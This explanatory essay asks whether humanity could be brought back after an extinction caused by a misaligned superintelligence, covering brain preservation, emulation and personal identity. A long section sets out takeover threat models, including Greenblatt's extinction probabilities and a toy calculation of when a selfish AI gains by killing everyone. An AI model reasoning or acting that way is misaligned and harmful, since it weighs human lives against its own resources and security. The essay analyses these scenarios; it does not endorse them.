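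Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a model in which the later steps could not happen until there was oxygen. Intelligence was more likely to evolve in that model, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance was below one in a trillion. Earth's history is a single case and can't settle the dispute, because the fossils could be the same whether that history was lucky or typical.

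Both arguments concern the whole path from lifeless matter to humans. After an extinction, evolution would have to repeat only the steps that the disaster undid. The table uses the five steps that Mills and colleagues found most often in earlier work: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. It assumes that a billion years are left and conditions are already suitable.

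| What survives | Steps to repeat | Chance if each step takes 10 billion years on average | Chance if each takes 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 10% | almost 100% |
| Complex single cells | 2 | 0.5% | almost 100% |
| Bacteria, including ones that make oxygen | 3 | 0.015% | 99.7% |
| Nothing | 5 | about 1 in 13 million | 97% |

The last row is too optimistic even if there are no hard steps. Oxygen took about four billion years to approach its present level. If it rose as slowly again, a sterilized Earth would become too hot before oxygen reached that level.

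Intelligent life would be much more likely to evolve again if many animals survived. Crows already use tools and octopuses solve problems, and they would no longer face competition from humans. But whatever evolved would not be human, so it would meet only the least demanding goal for undoing our extinction, that some life exists.

### A surviving AI

After a nuclear war or a plague, the cause of the deaths would eventually disappear. Fallout decays, soot settles, and a disease dies out when it has no hosts left. Plants would soon grow through the streets. Full recovery would be slow. It took about ten million years after the worst known mass extinction, 252 million years ago, but that is only 1% of the time Earth has left to support life.

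An AI that survived could prevent this recovery without trying to. It might use the sunlight, land and minerals that living things need, and it could take them much faster than life could return. Roughly 30,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the land. If solar panels covered all of it and converted a fifth into electricity, they would supply about 300 times the energy people use now. Industry growing at 15% a year would need that much in about 40 years. Forests couldn't recover under the panels, and if the AI then mined the whole planet for material, they would have no land to grow on.

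A surviving AI would also be a stronger competitor than any new intelligent species had faced before. If humans with only stone tools blocked the Neanderthals, an AI with factories could block newcomers far more thoroughly. An intelligent species descended from crows or raccoons could build a civilization only where the AI allowed it.

Not every surviving AI would have this effect. One might move its industry into space, or set aside some land for nature while giving up little. It might also speed up recovery by replanting forests and breeding animals. If an AI broke down after ten thousand years, life could spread again from wherever it had survived, with almost all of the billion years left.

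## Could the people who died be brought back?

An AI could repopulate the planet from stored genomes without bringing back anyone who died. Suppose it grows a healthy baby from the genome of a violinist who died in the extinction. The baby has the violinist's eyes and perhaps musical talent, but it can't play the violin and doesn't remember the violinist's husband. It is like an identical twin born much later, and identical twins are separate people.

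DNA doesn't record how a lifetime changed a person's brain, and an AI would need that information to bring the person back. To re-create a particular violinist, it would have to reproduce the wiring of that violinist's brain out of a vast number of possible ones.

### When is a person beyond recovery?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives two example definitions of death: the irreversible end of the organism's functioning as a whole, and the irreversible loss of personhood. Both depend on what counts as irreversible, which changes as medicine improves.

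In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a definition of death that doesn't depend on current medicine. Information-theoretic death happens when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could work out, even in principle, what they were. *Information-Theoretic Death*, a page on Merkle's website, compares a person to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but a good enough technician could recover the data from its disk, unless someone had burned the disk and stirred the ashes. The page's human example of information-theoretic death is someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated.

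Merkle's page defines "in principle" by the ultimate limits of technology, and he accepts that a discovery such as time travel would change what counts as recoverable. If the phrase meant "with unlimited computing power", even a burned brain would count as recoverable.

Under this definition, people don't die the moment their hearts stop. Synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, remain identifiable for several hours, according to the page. After that, decay gradually destroys the evidence.

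### How much information is in a person?

A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If 10 bytes are enough to describe each one, then a person takes up

100 trillion × 10 bytes = 10^15 bytes, or 1 petabyte,

and all 8.2 billion people alive take up about 8 yottabytes (8 × 10^24 bytes).

Ten bytes per connection is a reasonable guess for a bare wiring diagram. Identifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons receives a signal takes 37 bits, or just under five bytes, which leaves about five bytes for the connection's strength and position. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simplified working model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which is close to the first estimate.

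A petabyte is about 600,000 times as much data as a person's genome. It would fill three quartz discs of the kind that can each hold 230,000 genomes, and storing a petabyte for everyone would take 23 billion discs. DNA is much more compact. At two bits per letter, a single copy of all 8 yottabytes would weigh about 35 kilograms, so storage space probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

The estimate covers only the finished wiring diagram, and the images needed to produce it take up far more storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a detailed scan of one human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two million petabytes. An AI could scan one brain at a time and delete the images afterward, but only if it knew which details it could safely discard.

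Nobody knows that yet. The estimate leaves out how readily each neuron fires, the molecules inside it, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the hormones that reach the brain from the rest of the body. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) write in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that most studies support a role for synapses in storing memories but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. If each synapse needed 1,000 bytes instead of 10, the total would rise to 800 yottabytes, which an AI might still be able to store. Discovering after the brains were gone that it had saved the wrong details would be much worse than needing more storage.

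### Scanning people before or as they die

Scanning a brain in enough detail currently means destroying it. Researchers fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Hospital scanners leave the brain intact but can't show single neurons. A superintelligence might invent a harmless method that can.

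The scan would provide the data for whole-brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original because it reproduces the brain's internal causes, from a simulation, which may produce the same behavior in some other way. Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Furthest wiring map | What models can do |
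|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 302 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic movements in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete | Reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, or 0.2% of the brain | Imitate small circuits with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, or about a millionth of the brain | Test whether computers can run a network that large |

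The fly figure comes from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), which presents a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the number of neurons. The next target is 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, or 2% to 3% of the whole. Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

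A wiring map doesn't show how strongly the neurons affect each other or how they change with experience. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons sends commands to a simulated body. The model uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and separately trained software moves the legs. The simulation largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

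Two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. The result showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is little evidence that a real fly's brain has been copied. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

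Feeding and grooming are also instincts that fruit flies have in common with one another. Bringing back a particular person would mean recovering what that person had learned, and the fly simulation doesn't test that.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of neuroscientists in which the median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. They answered before the rapid AI progress of 2026, and a superintelligence could presumably develop emulation much sooner. To emulate people it had already killed, though, it would still need their brains to scan.

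### Preserving brains to read later

A brain can be stored until better technology exists if something stops it from decaying. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method they had tried on rabbit and pig brains. They pumped a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, gradually added antifreeze, and cooled the brain to −135 °C, so that it turned glassy without forming ice. The tissue is dead, but its synaptic connections are intact, so a future AI would probably scan the brain rather than thaw it. Companies and nonprofits have preserved several hundred people by various methods, and nobody has revived any of them.

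Surgery provides some evidence that memories survive when the brain shuts down. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their hearts stop and their brains show no electrical activity. Patients routinely recover fully after 30 minutes in this state, so long-term memories can't depend on continuous activity. This doesn't show that a chemical fixative preserves every structure that memories depend on.

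Respondents to the 2024 survey gave a median probability of 41% that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behavior was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded the brain's activity during life.

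The first two figures are oddly close, given that an emulation needs far more information than a single memory. Perhaps many respondents think preservation saves either nearly everything or nothing. They may also have been guessing, since some called their own answers speculation.

The survey also had low response rates, about 12% among the memory specialists it reached and 7% among other neuroscientists. The specialists gave a lower median, 30% against 50%, but too few responded to rule out chance. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation, although the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

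Physicians were less optimistic. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) asked 334 American doctors to consider a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with every synapse intact. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough memory and personality for revival to be possible someday. In a separate question, 47% found revival implausible and 28% found it plausible. Most doctors don't study memory, so the neuroscientists' answers probably deserve more weight.

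Both surveys asked what any future technology might achieve, so the doubts apply to a superintelligence too. If preserving a brain erases what matters, even a superintelligence could not recover it. The questions also assumed nearly perfect preservation, which would be hard to achieve during a global catastrophe.

### Rebuilding people from the traces they left

If no brains survived, an AI could still try to re-create people from DNA, letters, photographs, videos and medical records. People already make software imitations of individuals, which the futurist Martine Rothblatt calls "mindclones". *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists conscious avatars as the goal and describes their current status as "available in unconscious formats".

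Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a diary to explain the problem with this approach. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

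Even a complete transcript of everything a person said would leave most of their brain unknown. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 470 million words, or about 3 gigabytes of text. Adding their genome brings the total to less than 1/200,000 of a petabyte. Eighty years of continuous video would take up about 2.5 petabytes, but much of it would show walls and ceilings. It would record what the person saw and did but miss most of what they thought.

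An AI could fill many of the gaps with good guesses. A woman who grew up in Lisbon almost certainly spoke Portuguese. But suppose the records leave open 100 private facts, such as whether she ever regretted her marriage, and each could equally well be true or false. Then

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

different people fit the same records. If the AI could guess each fact correctly 90% of the time, it would still have only a 0.003% chance of getting all 100 right, and would get ten wrong on average.

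Ten mistakes might not matter much, because living people misremember things too. But the AI couldn't find out which ten they were, because every friend who could have corrected it would be dead. The method would also work best for people who wrote and filmed a lot, and could do almost nothing for a baby or for a herder whose name was never in any computer.

### Would the copy be the same person?

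Suppose an AI used a perfect record of someone who died to create a person with all of their memories. Philosophers disagree about whether this would bring back the person who died.

*Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, is the best-known defense of the view that someone who died might be brought back. Psychological connections include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a belief. Parfit calls two moments of a life strongly connected if there are at least half as many connections between them as there are between one day and the next in an ordinary life. Overlapping chains of strong connections make up psychological continuity. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but she is psychologically continuous with that child if each year of her life is strongly connected to the one before.

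Parfit also discusses what must cause the continuity. The narrowest version of the view accepts only the normal cause, a brain that keeps working. A wider version accepts any reliable cause, including an accurate scan, and the widest accepts any cause. If a reconstruction relied on guesses from records and they all happened to be right, only the widest version would count it.

On bodily views, a person is a living organism, or at least needs the same living brain to remain the same person. The re-created violinist would then be someone else, with convincing memories of a life she never lived. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Merkle's page quotes, called this position "body-identity". He favored "pattern-identity" and called everything except the pattern "mere jelly".

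The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a famous argument for the bodily view. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up with all the memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If that makes Charles Fawkes, then Charles's brother Robert could wake up the same way and be Fawkes too. But two people can't both be the same man, and there is no reason to choose one brother over the other. Williams concluded that matching memories aren't enough to make someone the same person. An AI could raise the same problem by running the violinist's file a thousand times.

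Whether the AI made a second copy in another building seems irrelevant to whether the violinist survives. Yet her survival would depend on it if a copy were the original only when no other copy existed. Parfit argued that people should care about psychological continuity in survival, rather than identity, and each copy has that continuity. On this view, waking up as a copy could be about as good as waking up tomorrow morning, even if the copy isn't strictly the same person.

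| What the AI does | Psychological view | Bodily view |
|---|---|---|
| Clones someone from stored DNA | A new person | A new person |
| Repairs and revives a preserved body | The same person, if the memories survived | Perhaps the same person |
| Runs or rebuilds a scanned brain | The same person, or as good as | A copy |
| Makes a best guess from records | Doubtful, because the AI invented some memories | A new person |

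No experiment could settle this, because the new violinist would sincerely say she was the old one whichever view is right. Greenblatt's definition of extinction avoids the dispute by relying on what each person would accept. That is a sensible rule for counting deaths, but someone could agree to emulation and still be wrong about surviving it.

### Why the order of events matters

An AI could learn to make new humans long after killing the old ones, because a genome recorded on a quartz disc can last for billions of years. But an unpreserved brain in a warm room lasts only hours or days. If an AI killed everyone and learned to read brains a thousand years later, almost nothing but bones would be left. The argument that a surviving AI will eventually acquire any skill it lacks is therefore much weaker when applied to bringing back the people who died.

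The AI wouldn't have to know how to read brains before it killed anyone, as long as it preserved them. The volume is manageable. At about 1.3 liters each, 8.2 billion brains would take up 11 million cubic meters, roughly four times as much as the Great Pyramid of Giza. Reaching them in time would be harder. If one robot could preserve four brains a day, the number of robots would depend on how quickly people died:

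| Time over which everyone dies | Robots needed |
|---|---|
| One day | About 2 billion |
| One year | About 5.6 million |
| Ten years | About 560,000 |

An AI that attacked suddenly would face the least resistance but have the least time to preserve people. The brain-scanning robots in *AI 2027* could save most people's memories only if enough robots were already waiting nearby. An AI that had disarmed humanity first would have more time to preserve people.

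Whether people could be brought back also depends on how they died. A nerve poison might leave brains intact for a few hours, but a nuclear fireball would destroy them. In an accidental extinction, people might die over decades from heat or hunger, with no machines assigned to collect their bodies. An erratic AI probably wouldn't have planned to collect them either.

An AI that later regretted the extinction could still make new humans, but it could restore the dead only if it had preserved or scanned them at the time. It would have needed a reason to do so while it was killing them or letting them die.

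## Would a superintelligence have reason to spare or re-create humans?

How long extinction lasted would depend on the AI's motives as well as its abilities. Most writing about AI motives is about whether an AI would kill people, but the same motives would affect whether it brought them back. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt argue that sparing humanity would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even slight concern for people could be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think an AI probably wouldn't have even slight concern.

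### The price of sparing humanity

Suppose an AI has taken over and wants as many resources as it can get. Nearly all of them are in distant galaxies, which the expansion of the universe is slowly carrying out of reach. Because this happens over billions of years, an AI that set out a year later would lose roughly a billionth of the total.

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treats delay as the main disadvantage to the AI of keeping people alive, since it would have to slow its factories or stop to build shelters. The delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Keeping Earth livable would probably use less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would use fewer resources, and keeping people only as emulations would use the least, perhaps a trillionth.

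Christiano made a similar argument in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. It could also end up slightly wanting people gone. Christiano argues that even a tiny preference either way would matter more than anything the AI could gain from our land and atoms.

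One objection is that a billionth of the reachable universe is still enormous. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would kill them if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of 100 billion stars. It would have to value human lives about 12,500 times as much before it gave up the galaxy.

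Greenblatt has replied to this objection by distinguishing two kinds of slight concern for humans. An AI with the first kind would always set aside a small share of its resources for humans, so it would set aside more as its resources grew. An AI with the second kind would care about humans a little but care more about other uses for the resources they need, however much it already had. Greenblatt accepts that the second AI wouldn't spare anyone, but thinks the first kind of concern is fairly natural. Greenblatt argues that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

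This is some evidence that minds can have such concern, but it comes from humans. The small share of resources needed to spare humans matters only if an AI is willing to give it up, and Christiano and Greenblatt can't show that it would be.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over. It starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motivation isn't enough. The chance that they have it and that it suffices is

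0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 68%,

which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. That lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

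| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | If expansion doesn't kill everyone, about a quarter of people die on average, including cases of extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%. In the other cases, roughly 75%, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. Expected deaths are therefore about 50% of everyone alive.

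The result depends mostly on the 85% chance of slight concern, which Greenblatt doesn't defend in detail. The reader with the star example put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. At 15%, slight concern would exist and be enough to spare people in only 12% of takeovers, instead of 68%. Expansion could then kill most people in up to 88% of takeovers, before allowing for AIs that care a lot or don't want to expand.

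Greenblatt gives two reasons an AI might keep people alive. It might care about them because of its training, or someone else might give it an incentive to spare them. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers would treat it better if it spared people.

A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each can work out what the other would do. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply that history has many branches, and in some of them humans may have kept control of AI. If those humans predicted that our AI would spare us, they might give AIs in their branch something our AI would value. This would require our AI to accept the reasoning and people in other branches to prefer spending their resources on us. The same reader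 gave acausal trade about a 1% chance of providing the motive.

### When slight concern would fail

Greenblatt lists three cases in which an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die. Two of them, an industrial race between AIs and an AI that never gets around to protecting people, could cause extinction by accident. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In a race, a few days' head start hardly changes the total resources the AIs can reach, but it could greatly change each one's share.

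The third case is impatience. If an AI values everything 3% less for each year it has to wait, delaying its whole expansion by a month costs it

0.03 ÷ 12 = 0.25%

of the total. That is 2.5 million times a billionth. For the cost to be as low as a billionth, the AI's discount rate would have to be about 0.0000012% a year. The claim that humans are cheap to spare therefore applies only to extraordinarily patient AIs.

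Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from ruling the distant future, and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans that benefited it soon. If it seized power anyway, its impatience would no longer help people, and they would need it to strongly want to keep them alive.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no mercy

Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the sun's light, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024). If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that share of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to the wealth of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but he won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Likewise, the small loss of energy would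 make an AI more likely to spare Earth only if it had some wish to do so.

The analogy works against the people Yudkowsky was answering, who argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. In the replies to *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum copy of the same essay, readers offered analogies more favorable to humanity. One noted that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of $170 billion, a share over a million times larger than Earth's share of sunlight. Another imagined that Arnault had taken over your company, which used to pay you $77 a year, and that you asked to keep the $77 so you wouldn't starve. A real person would probably agree. But both replies rely on Arnault being human, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would share this kind of decency.

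Soares gives three reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them:

- Living things contain energy, and an AI could use it without giving up any other source. It could harvest both the forests and the sun.
- If it used all the sun's light, Earth would freeze, whether or not the AI wanted anything from Earth.
- People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival. Soares thinks getting rid of people would be easier than watching them forever.

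Christiano doubts that the third reason would apply to a very powerful AI. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might still have to kill people to be safe, so Christiano considers killing more plausible during a takeover than after an AI has secured its power.

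Soares replied that the post was about a completely indifferent AI, so arguments about slight concern were about a different question. Soares also thinks that giving an AI even a tiny amount of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI might instead care about something resembling humans and replace us with an improved version. People who protect nature might similarly redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffer.

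*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes their position that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Another page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, applies the first point to curiosity. An AI might not need curiosity, because it could learn about the world without any such feeling. If it did like interesting things, it could probably build minds that interested it more than ours.

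These arguments are stronger against re-creating humans than against sparing them, because an AI might respect the fact that living people already exist. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* described an AI that had learned from human culture not to trample on other beings. It would leave humanity alone, but if there were no humans, it would have no urge to make any.

Some slight preferences about humans would also be worse for them than indifference. In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, a reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness couldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm people, but acting on slight cruelty, like acting on slight kindness, would take only a small share of its resources. If an AI brought people back, that alone wouldn't show that it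 meant them well.

### Selling the dead to aliens

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI would just kill us, with one exception. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after an AI takeover, the AI keeps detailed records of people. Its probes spread through space for a very long time and eventually meet aliens protected by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run the people in them as digital minds, perhaps in a kind of zoo. The revived people could then debate whether it was technically true that everyone died. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't present this as a happy ending.

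Making this exception means accepting part of Greenblatt's argument. If aliens might pay for records of humans, an AI has a reason to keep them even if it doesn't care about people. But a buyer who wants to know how humans thought might be just as happy with a recording as with living humans. Only aliens who wanted the people themselves to survive would give the AI a reason to spare humans.

The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% estimated a 5% to 10% chance that trade with aliens would supply the motive to keep people alive. The aliens would have to regret the absence of humans in particular, because if they were only kind in general, they could use the same payment to create a trillion happy beings of some other species.

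Even a sale to aliens would not fully restore humanity. The aliens could bring back only what the AI had kept a record of, which might be brain scans or only genomes. They would also decide how to treat the people they revived, and the AI could sell the same person to many buyers.

### Would it kill half of humanity?

John Clark Levin disputes that people would die passively as an AI's industry spread. He expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo. The remaining 8% covers everything in between.

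These figures aren't conditional on takeover. If takeover covers the last two groups, its probability is 37%. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, expected deaths after a takeover are

(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%,

which matches Levin's own figure.

Levin compares this to airline accidents. In most of them nobody dies, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill around half the passengers. Likewise, Levin argues, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. Defenses can also work well and then fail suddenly. During a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths down until they run out of beds, and then many more patients die.

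But a crash affects all the passengers at once, whereas people are spread across a planet. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the world wars devastated some countries while barely touching others. A takeover that began with a war or a plague could also kill billions before the AI had enough control to stop the killing. Levin's argument is stronger for what happens afterward, because an AI that controls everything can decide what happens to the survivors and would rarely have a reason to spare only half of them.

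### Four options for an AI with a weak reason

An AI with only a slight or selfish reason to value humans could do several things short of giving people a good future.

| Option | Main cost to the AI | What it would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Leave humanity alive on a livable Earth | Slower expansion at first, and some policing | All the people, cultures and skills, as well as any trust it had earned |
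| Keep a few people in shelters | Building the shelters and moving people into them | The species and some of its cultures |
| Store records and let everyone die | Almost nothing for genomes, much more for billions of brains | Information to study or sell, and perhaps enough to restore people |
| Destroy now and re-create later | Nothing at first, then research, artificial wombs and child care | The chance to make new people, if genomes survive |

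Alexey Turchin, a writer who has collected selfish reasons for an AI to preserve humanity, debated some of these options with a critic online. The critic thought an AI would lose nothing by killing everyone if it kept a few yottabytes of genomes and brain wiring. That is the right order of magnitude for storing only the brain wiring diagrams of everyone alive. The critic compared killing humanity to wiping out bacteria, which would be no loss to someone who could later reinvent anything useful the bacteria made.

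Turchin replied that scanning everyone's brain would use a lot of a very young AI's resources. The AI might therefore have to keep people alive until it was more powerful, and by then their atoms would be worth little compared with everything else it owned. Turchin also suggested a space station with an apartment for each person. It would need about 1,000 cubic kilometers of material, which is about a billionth of Earth's volume, or 120 cubic meters for each of 8.2 billion people.

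Turchin estimated the selfish benefit too. A young AI should assign at least a 10% chance to being in a simulation and about a 10% chance to meeting aliens. If sparing humans had a one-in-ten chance of making a difference in each case, it would reduce the AI's risk of destruction by

(10% × 10%) + (10% × 10%) = 2%.

An AI that believed these figures should be willing to give up a billionth of its resources, since the benefit would be 20 million times as large. But all four figures are guesses. The critic had said earlier that the risk might be too small to justify giving up the resources, and that an AI might not know whether it was when it had to decide.

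The critic accepted that scanning could take a lot of resources early on but suggested preserving brains with chemicals or cold, which would take far fewer resources than building apartments. The AI could then scan the brains later, though it would still have to reach people before their brains decayed. Turchin's reply is therefore strongest if the AI wants people's memories. An AI that only wanted to be able to make humans again could store thousands of genomes on a single quartz disc without scanning any brains.

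The "Epistle to the Successor", an open letter to future AIs by Chakrabarti (2025), argues against destroying humans and re-creating them later. It argues that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than eliminating and resurrecting it. It adds that an AI can't yet know everything it might one day want humans for, so it should keep its options open, and that resurrected humans would have much less reason to trust the AI. The letter updates a 2023 appeal by James Miller, Olle Häggström and two others, and Chakrabarti hopes that developers will include it in AI training data.

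The letter adds that aliens might be able to tell original humans from re-created ones, perhaps because they had picked up decades of radio signals from Earth or were watching it now. If so, an AI couldn't kill everyone and later present newly made people as proof of its good character. This matters only if such aliens exist and the AI cares what they think.

It is doubtful that sparing people would demand less of an AI than re-creating them. Sparing them would take resources early on, when the AI had far fewer and was short of time. Re-creating a few thousand people could wait until it had vast resources, and might never be necessary. Wanting to keep its options open would also give the AI a reason to spare people only while it was unsure whether it needed them.

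An AI's choice would depend on why it valued humans. If it cared about the people who exist, it would leave them alive. If it only liked having some humans around, a few thousand in shelters would be enough, and newly created humans might be too. An AI that valued humans for trade might need only records of them. An AI that wanted a reputation for treating weaker beings well would have to spare people, because bringing back its victims would also be evidence that it had killed them.

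### Does being able to re-create people make killing them more likely?

The ability to re-create humans matters most to an AI that might find them useful later and doesn't mind which ones it has. It makes little difference to an AI that cares about the people now alive, since new people wouldn't replace them, and none to an AI that doesn't care about humans and never expects to need them.

Suppose killing everyone would save such an AI 1 unit of resources. It thinks there is a 5% chance that it will later need humans, in which case not having any would cost it 100 units. If it can't re-create them, killing everyone has an expected cost of

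0.05 × 100 = 5 units.

The AI spares humans because its expected loss from killing them is more than it would save. If it could re-create them using 10 units, the expected loss would fall to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, and it would gain by killing them. For a purely selfish AI, being able to bring humans back with few resources can only weaken this reason for sparing them.

By the time an AI could be sure of re-creating humans, it would have little reason to kill them, which reduces the danger. It probably has the most to gain from killing people early, when they could still threaten it or slow it down. It will probably be best at re-creating them much later, after its industry has spread and Earth has become a tiny part of what it owns.

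An early AI might still kill people because it expected to learn how to re-create them eventually. Believing that killing is reversible makes it more tempting, and an AI could believe this long before it was true. A careful AI would notice that it had never grown a human from stored data, and that it might break down before it learned how. An overconfident AI, or one racing against rivals, might kill everyone and leave the problem of re-creating them for later.

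Chakrabarti asks any AI determined to destroy life on Earth to first make sure it has the technical ability to restore that life. An AI that did this would not destroy life in the mistaken belief that it could bring it back, and people would have more time. But an AI that developed the ability would lose one selfish reason to spare people, which is that it could not bring them back.

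## Would re-creating humanity make up for destroying it?

Suppose an AI kills everyone and, a thousand years later, fills the planet with newly made people who are healthy and free. The 8.2 billion people it killed would still be dead unless it could also restore them, and philosophers disagree about whether a copy of a dead person is that person. Whether the new people make up for anything depends on why the extinction was bad.

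### An interrupted humanity and a final end

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, if only because people would suffer and die early. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason, and their views fall into three groups.

Equivalence views hold that human extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Killing everyone would be the worst possible massacre because it would have the most victims, but if everyone freely chose not to have children, the end of humanity would not be bad at all. On these views, the absence of people afterward isn't part of the harm, so a thousand-year gap is as bad as a permanent end, and re-creating humanity would not undo any of the harm. Re-creation could help only indirectly. People who knew they were the last might feel a special despair, because so much of what they valued depended on others coming after them.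 A promise of re-creation might comfort them, but it would do so just as well if it were false.

On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what never happens afterward. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone ends humanity's future. If someone re-created humanity after that war, the outcome could be closer to that of the 99% war.

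The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of 100 years. That is five billion people per century, so a gap of 1,000 years would cost 50 billion lives, or 0.01% of the total. But future happy lives are only one of the things that further-loss theorists care about:

- Some value science, art and progress toward justice. New people could continue this work if they had good enough records of it.
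- Some care about the dead being remembered. The new people could remember them only if the AI passed on their names and stories.
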